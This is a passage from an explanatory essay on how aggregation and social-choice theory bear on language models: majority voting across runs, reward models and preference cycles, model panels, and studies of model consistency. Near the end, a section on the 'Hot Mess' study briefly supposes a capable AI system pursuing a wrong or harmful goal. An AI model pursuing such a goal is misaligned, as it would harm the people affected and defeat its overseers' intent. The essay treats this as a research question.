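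Whole-set voting can also overrule a majority when the majority answers are already consistent. Suppose four of ten replies have no for all three questions, three have yes for all three, and three have yes for whether the supplier will be on time and no for the other two. The majority answers are consistent, and they include a yes on the supplier, by six to four. But the most common set of answers is three noes, so the company concludes that the supplier will be late.

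When each reply answers many questions, few replies may match in full. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of departing from its usual answer on each of twenty unconnected questions, only about 12 per cent of its replies will give the usual answer to all twenty.

If only the two premises are put to a vote, each gets a majority of yes answers. The answer to the last question, whether both are true, is then also yes, although two thirds of the replies to that question are no.

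*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need premises. A program goes through the questions in order. For each one, it discards any reply that conflicts with the answers already accepted and takes a vote among the rest. This is a sequential priority rule, so whether the supplier passes can depend on the order of the questions.

Another method resembles the distance-based rules. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a 2021 system called BeliefBank stored a model's answers and used a solver to change those that clashed most with the others. It then included the corrected answers when it asked the model new questions.

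The company could even pick one reply at random and take every answer from it. It would lose only the extra accuracy it hoped to gain by voting.

### One score for each response

Developers also combine judgments when they train a model on human feedback. In the usual method, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score responses so that the scores predict these choices. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

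Suppose three equal groups of raters produce Condorcet's cycle among three responses, so that two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can match these majorities, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, some set of scores matches every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle.

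Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the odds that a rater prefers one response to another are *e* raised to the difference between their scores. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use it to show how far the scores must be from matching the ratings. Odds of two to one require a difference of about 0.69. Three such differences add up to about 2.08, but the differences around a cycle from A back to A must add up to zero.

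If raters see each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, as it would if the raters had tossed coins. Its scores are consistent but no longer show that the raters' disagreement followed a pattern.

Showing one pair more often breaks the tie. These are the best-fitting scores for the same raters:

| | A | B | C |
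|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs shown equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B shown twice as often | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0 |
| B and C shown twice as often | 0 | 0.13 | −0.13 |

Later training can magnify such small gaps. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result, which multiplies each response's original probability by *e* raised to the power of its score times a chosen strength. If the strength is 10 and the three responses start out equally likely, the scores in the second row lead the model to give A about 75 per cent of the time, C 20 per cent and B 5 per cent, even though two thirds of the raters prefer C to A. Whoever decides which pairs to show raters can influence the result, much as a chair can by setting the order of votes.

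### What the scores give up

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) was an early attempt to apply Arrow's and Sen's theorems to human feedback. A reward model always produces a consistent ranking, so it must violate some other condition of Arrow's theorem, and independence is one it violates. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Bradley-Terry model fitted with unlimited data and a separate score for every response ranks responses as the Borda count does, by how often each beats a randomly chosen alternative.

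*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the problem with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. If each person compares the colours in pairs, red wins seven of its ten comparisons, blue six and green two. Red therefore gets the highest score, even though three of the five like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by three to two.

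All five people rank green just below red, so green acts like a slightly worse copy of red. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of copies can affect the scores. One remedy gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but it requires a definition of closeness.

Some developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The scores then rank the responses by how many pairs each one wins, so blue would win. In a three-way cycle, each response wins one pair, so all three still tie.

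Real reward models calculate all their scores from the same learned weights, so the scores can't be set separately, and unanimity preservation can fail too. Halpern and colleagues describe a result from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) in which such a model ranks one response above another that every rater prefers. This can happen when the comparison has little effect on the overall fit, because getting it backwards may let the model fit the rest better.

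The scores also guarantee consistency only among responses to the same prompt. Suppose raters are divided as the three judges were, and they assess answers about the contract, the breach and liability in three separate prompts. Two thirds prefer "yes" on the contract, two thirds "yes" on the breach, and two thirds "no" on liability. A reward model that fits these ratings gives the majority answers the highest scores, and a language model that learns to give the highest-scoring answer to each prompt contradicts itself as the court did.

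A majority vote among raters who are each consistent could make a single model incoherent, even though the model itself contains no voters. Developers could prevent this by asking raters to compare whole sets of answers, if they knew which questions were linked.

### How often ratings run in a circle

Liu and colleagues prove that, if raters' rankings are random enough, the probability that the responses contain a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. Their result allows some responses to be more popular than others, but only up to a fixed limit. A cycle among poor responses may not matter much. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats all of them.

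In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) measured how often majority preferences contain cycles. Two groups of five professional designers ranked four AI-generated images per prompt on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion. Majority preferences contained a cycle for 6 to 15 per cent of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with about 21 per cent expected from random rankings. Using the same analysis, they found cycles in 11 per cent of samples from a survey about sushi and 15 per cent of samples from a set of film ratings.

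No designer's own comparisons formed a cycle, so the cycles came from combining the designers' rankings. We can tell because these data include every member's ranking, which the records of most boards and parliaments don't. Zhu and colleagues think the low rates of cycles suggest that the designers share a weak common taste, with individual variation, rather than belonging to opposed factions. The rates differed from those of random rankings by a statistically clear margin for only four of the nine criteria.

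Developers who find a cycle may treat it as a mistake. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for cyclic labels and corrects those that conflict with a trusted reward model or gives them less weight. This makes sense if one careless rater produced the cycle, but if it came from combining the labels of several raters, each of them consistent, the correction overrules some of them.

A reward model that can't tell two responses apart must give them the same score, so any disagreement about them is lost. Dong and colleagues prove that distinguishing more responses reduces this loss but can expose more cycles that no scores can fit. In experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, the total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail. But a model that can make finer distinctions can always ignore them, so its best possible fit is never worse. The rise in total error beyond the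 medium level therefore probably reflects how the scores were fitted, not a limit on what scores can express.

### Keeping the cycle

Another kind of model compares two responses directly to predict which one raters will prefer, so it doesn't have to put all the responses on one scale. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested such models on artificial data in which A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third. Scores can get at most two of these comparisons right. The more flexible models learned all three, except for a very small version of one type.

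In Nash learning from human feedback, developers train the language model so that raters prefer its responses as often as possible, even against the strongest rival. If responses A, B and C form a balanced cycle, the best strategy is to give each a third of the time, because any fixed choice would lose to one of the others. If one response beats every other, the model always gives that one.

Halpern and colleagues report that this method has the best worst-case guarantee, up to small terms, of any that uses the same comparisons. When raters' choices closely follow how much they value each response, the ordinary method's worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the actual average benefit is at least about twice as high. Randomising seems acceptable when someone asks for a poem, but it is harder to defend when two people ask the same question about their legal rights.

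### Panels of models

The theorems apply most directly to a panel of separate models. Each model can give its own consistent answers to all the questions, and the panel's designer can count their votes equally on each question. The models may disagree in ways the designer can't predict, so universal domain is also a reasonable requirement.

People set up panels hoping that different models will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether they do, using nine models from seven developers. The task was to classify whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

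Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel of nine models is equivalent to with the formula 9 / (1 + 8r), where r is the average correlation between two models' errors. On the main set of questions, r was 0.39, which gives about 2.2 votes. Other sets gave between 2.0 and 2.5. An unlimited number of models with a correlation of 0.39 would be equivalent to only about 2.6 votes. By a rougher estimate, panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

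The panel of nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely more than its best member at 71.8 per cent. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 per cent. Giving more weight to the more accurate models hardly helped, because weighting doesn't make the votes independent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently. Newer models have since replaced those on the panel.

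Models that think alike make a panel less useful for finding the truth, but also less likely to contradict itself. If nine models all wrongly believe that a contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is liable, the panel is wrong but consistent. If they instead divide evenly among the three judges' opinions, the panel contradicts itself, even though majorities may be right about both the contract and the breach. Kohli's questions weren't linked, so the results don't show how often real panels contradict themselves.

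Discussion can improve a panel's accuracy if its members differ. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from different developers exchange short messages until they agreed. The models estimated the number of discs in a jar, assessed research papers and forecast football results. In each task, their agreed answers were more accurate than the average of their separate ones. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion in the two tasks where the researchers tested such groups.

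A panel couldn't contradict itself if its members came to share one consistent view of several linked questions. But these models discussed one question at a time. If they compromised on each figure separately, they could end up like the three GDP forecasters, whose agreed figures for productivity and employment didn't multiply to their agreed figure for GDP.

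## How consistent trained models are when measured

People call models, like groups, incoherent for different reasons. A model's answers to linked questions may contradict each other, its preferences may be circular or change with the wording, or it may fail to pursue one goal throughout a long task. A good score on one of these is weak evidence of a good score on the others.

Aggregation leaves a recognisable pattern. If we call one conversation with a model a run, the mark of aggregation is that every run is consistent but the majority answers over many runs are not, as with the company's questions about its supplier. Other patterns point to other causes:

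| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Each run is consistent, but the majority answers are not | Aggregation |
| A single run contradicts itself | The model fails to connect facts it has stored, or makes a mistake in reasoning |
| Answers from separate runs contradict each other | Sensitivity to wording, unconnected facts, or random switching between consistent views |

A researcher can observe aggregation directly only by recording the answers to all the linked questions in each of many runs. Most of the evidence is less direct, but some of it can still rule aggregation out.

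### Questions with linked answers

The simplest way to test a model's consistency is to ask it the same question in different words. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 families of logically equivalent questions, 1,750 in all. Some versions only rephrase the original, while others use a double negative or the contrapositive, which turns "if it's a dog, it's an animal" into "if it isn't an animal, it isn't a dog".

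GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 per cent of the original questions correctly, but gave consistent answers in only 60.3 per cent of the families. The older o4-mini, which OpenAI built for reasoning, was consistent in 96.9 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini scored lowest on contrapositives (72.4 per cent) and double negatives (84.6 per cent), and scored 94 to 100 per cent on simple rephrasings.

If each run is consistent, a majority vote across the runs can't accept a statement and reject its contrapositive, because the court's problem arises only with three or more linked propositions.

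Random switching between consistent views could produce some of these contradictions if each version is put to the model once, in its own conversation. A model that takes one view 90 per cent of the time and the opposite view otherwise will give two conflicting answers 18 per cent of the time. But switching should affect simple rephrasings as much as contrapositives, and contradictions were less common between rephrasings. A failure to work out the logic fits the results better. If that is the cause, more reasoning should help, and it raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency to 85.4 per cent. It didn't help the larger GPT-5.4 overall, which improved on nested negatives but got worse on questions about "all" and "some".

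Aggregation is a more plausible explanation when a contradiction involves three linked judgments. If a model's answers place one event before a second, the second before a third, and the third before the first, majorities across runs could have produced this circle even though each run was consistent. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested relations in time, in space and between family members, and found that even o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 struggled to keep them consistent. Such contradictions show that something is wrong, but only repeated runs that each cover all the relations could show whether the individual runs were consistent.

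A medical test comes closest to the three-judge court. Reviewers of clinical trials use a standard procedure to judge whether a trial's design might have distorted its results. They answer detailed questions, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a verdict. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) compared the verdict that follows from a model's own detailed answers with the verdict the model gives directly. These are the totals, over five areas of possible bias, for cases where only one of the two verdicts was right:

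| | Only the direct verdict was right | Only the derived verdict was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 974 | 245 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 721 | 319 |

Both models often gave the right verdict but also gave detailed answers that implied the opposite. The pattern reversed in one of the five areas, where applying the rule to GPT 5.1's detailed answers gave the right verdict 196 times when its direct verdict was wrong, and its direct verdict was right 91 times when the rule gave the wrong one. So neither premises nor conclusions were always more reliable, as Bovens and Rabinowicz found for courts.

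These models resemble a judge whose findings on the contract and the breach don't support the judge's own verdict. If a model contradicts itself in this way in every run, a majority vote across runs only reproduces the contradiction. We can't determine from the totals whether that happened or whether the model switched between views, because they don't include separate results for the same case across repeated runs.

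### Preferences in larger models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether models have preferences that fit a single ranking. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and had 23 models choose between them two at a time. They presented each pair in both orders, usually asked each question ten times, and averaged the answers. Then they fitted a value to each outcome, with some random variation, and checked how well the values predicted the choices.

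Larger models gave more decisive answers, and a single set of values predicted each model's choices better. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles. Random choices between pairs would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 per cent. The values of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, reworded them or placed them after long stretches of unrelated software text.

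A later paper, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on four subjects. The fitted values correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and subject.

When a choice was close, GPT-4o tended to pick whichever option was labelled "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". A common criticism is that this shows the preferences are weak, or that the experiment measures something else. Mazeika and colleagues think that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always picking the same letter. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when offered a car or 3,000 dollars. But it consistently chose the money when the sum was 10,000 dollars and the car when it was 1,000, as someone would if they valued the car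 at about 3,000 dollars.

The other main criticism is that what a model says when forced to choose between two short descriptions may not show what it would do in a different role or on a real task. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in part by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60 per cent of the time, which is well above chance when there are many options, but they often named something else.

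Studies of behaviour give weaker support for a single ranking. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model how probable various facts are and what it would decide, then work out which costs would make those decisions best. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that they found only moderate coherence. It also reports that when Zhou and Ackerman offered models outcomes the models said they preferred, the models did not reliably work harder. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a similar gap between stated preferences and behaviour. A model might therefore rank outcomes consistently when asked but not use that ranking to decide what to do.

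### When averaging creates order

Combining a model's answers can make inconsistent choices look consistent, whereas in the court, combining consistent opinions produces an inconsistent result.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short stories in which each story described the violation of a different moral principle, and asked which was worse. The seven principles, which included fairness, loyalty and physical care for others, made 21 pairs. Each model judged six versions of the stories in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. Wasson and colleagues recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, so they didn't need to repeat the question.

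In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the principles. But swapping the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, the swap moved physical harm from the worst of Grok's seven violations to the second least bad. Indifference could explain a change that large only if Grok was close to indifferent about many of the pairs.

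When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual set.

*Utility Engineering* averages over both orders of the options, so some of the coherence it reports may come from the averaging. But Mazeika and colleagues averaged the same way for small and large models, so averaging alone doesn't explain why larger models had fewer preference cycles.

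### Can several consistent views explain the cycles?

Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a mixture of consistent rankings could have produced each set of probabilities. Suppose a model judges harm worse than cheating 60 per cent of the time, and cheating worse than disloyalty 60 per cent of the time, but harm worse than disloyalty only 40 per cent of the time. Its majority answers form a cycle, yet each reply could come from a consistent ranking:

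| Share of replies | Worst | Second | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | harm | cheating | disloyalty |
| 20% | cheating | disloyalty | harm |
| 20% | disloyalty | harm | cheating |
| 20% | disloyalty | cheating | harm |

Other probabilities rule out such a mixture. If the model always judges harm worse than cheating and cheating worse than disloyalty, any consistent set of views behind its answers must also rank harm as worse than disloyalty. If the model judges harm worse than disloyalty only half the time, either some of those views are inconsistent or they change from one pair to the next.

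Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of consistent rankings, and the majority answers contained a cycle in 24. GPT-5.2 had two of the sets with cycles and DeepSeek had three. Grok had only three sets that fitted a mixture, and Llama 4 and Gemini had none. So aggregating a mixture of consistent rankings could account for at most eight of the 24 sets with cycles.

The models in this study had to answer without reasoning first, so the result may not hold for models that can reason before choosing. The people who rated the stories for severity may also have seen them differently from the models, which would affect what the rankings mean but not whether they exist.

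Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) give aggregation a larger role in their study of smaller models, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven openly available models compare 50 items on each of four subjects: moral dilemmas about a runaway car, jokes, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, preferred to sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

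A single ranking with random errors couldn't explain such patterns, even when Chawla and colleagues looked only at answers to the same wording with the options in the same order. They then fitted a mixture of up to five noisy rankings. It usually predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did, and the gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives. The table shows roughly how many rankings some of the models needed:

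| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts" and suggest that it comes from training on text and ratings by many people with different values. This explanation fits the moral dilemmas better than the factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular cities. The model may have stored several pieces of information about Denver without connecting them, so the parliament metaphor adds little here.

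The two studies are compatible because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly, and Wasson and colleagues tested for an exact fit. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that random errors affecting several comparisons together could look like separate rankings. They also acknowledge that nobody has confirmed the rankings by other means, such as examining the models' reasoning or internal activity.

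Unlike most tests of consistency, both studies can distinguish a mixture of consistent views from some other explanations, but they infer the views from separate comparisons. To observe directly whether aggregation produces inconsistency, a researcher could ask a model to rank all the items in one reply, repeat this many times, and look for cycles in the majority preferences. Each ranking would necessarily be consistent, like those of the designers whose majority preferences formed cycles over AI-generated images.

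### Rating organisations, animals and machines

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein ran a survey to question the assumption that a very intelligent AI system would pursue a single goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) restate the survey's design in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

Four people drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein asked the second group to judge how well one fixed set of values could explain each entry's behaviour, how well that behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entry was from a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". He didn't tell the participants the hypothesis, and he put the entries in random order.

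The more intelligent one group ranked an entry, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. This was true among living creatures, among AI models and among organisations.

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot, and the participants were a few researchers he knew. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. Some may also have treated simple behaviour as coherent. An ant does few things, so its behaviour is easy to describe as serving one purpose. A person acts in many more settings, and an observer who can't follow the person's plans may mistake them for confusion.

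The ratings of organisations show that these researchers saw the more intelligent ones as less single-minded. They don't show whether the organisations actually were, and they are even weaker evidence of why. The participants ranked names on a list and had no record of votes, members' opinions or incentives, so their rankings can't distinguish aggregation from bargaining or shifting attention as the cause. Size may also contribute, since a large company has more abilities than a small one and usually more projects that can conflict.

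The pattern could also come from the way people think of examples. An organisation may become well known because it's unusually capable or unusually focused. Organisations that are neither are less likely to come to mind, so intelligence and coherence could be negatively related on the list even if they're unrelated among organisations in general.

### Systematic and random errors

Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, used experiments instead of ratings. They gave models the same question many times and divided the models' errors into a systematic part, which comes from the average answer being wrong, and a random part, which comes from the answers varying. They call the random part's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

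A question with two possible answers shows how this works. The numbers use the Brier score, one of the measures in the paper, which squares the distance between the model's answer and the right one:

| Answers over many runs | Systematic part | Random part | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Right half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

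In this simple case, the random share equals the model's accuracy, so a model that is nearly always right gets a very high incoherence score, and one that is always wrong counts as perfectly coherent.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, which were current in mid-2025. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, with at least 30 answers to each. In general, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that were random. This was true even when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

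Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their systematic error fell faster than their random error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AI systems may be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

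A critical essay, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the experiments don't support this conclusion. It says that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that a system could make very few errors, nearly all of them random, and still pursue a harmful goal effectively. A reply on the paper's behalf concedes that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for AI safety. It also concedes that "coherence" was a confusing name for what the experiments measured, which it describes as "cross-sample error-consistency". In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the result about long tasks their most robust finding.

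That finding has another possible explanation. Longer arguments about a question may support several plausible answers where a short one supports only one. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it.

Aggregation doesn't explain the random errors, because they are differences between single runs. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the random part of the error shrank in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the systematic part stayed the same. They scored each question separately, so the averaged answers couldn't contradict each other as the court's did. During a long task, an agent often can't undo an action and try again, so there may be no set of runs to average.
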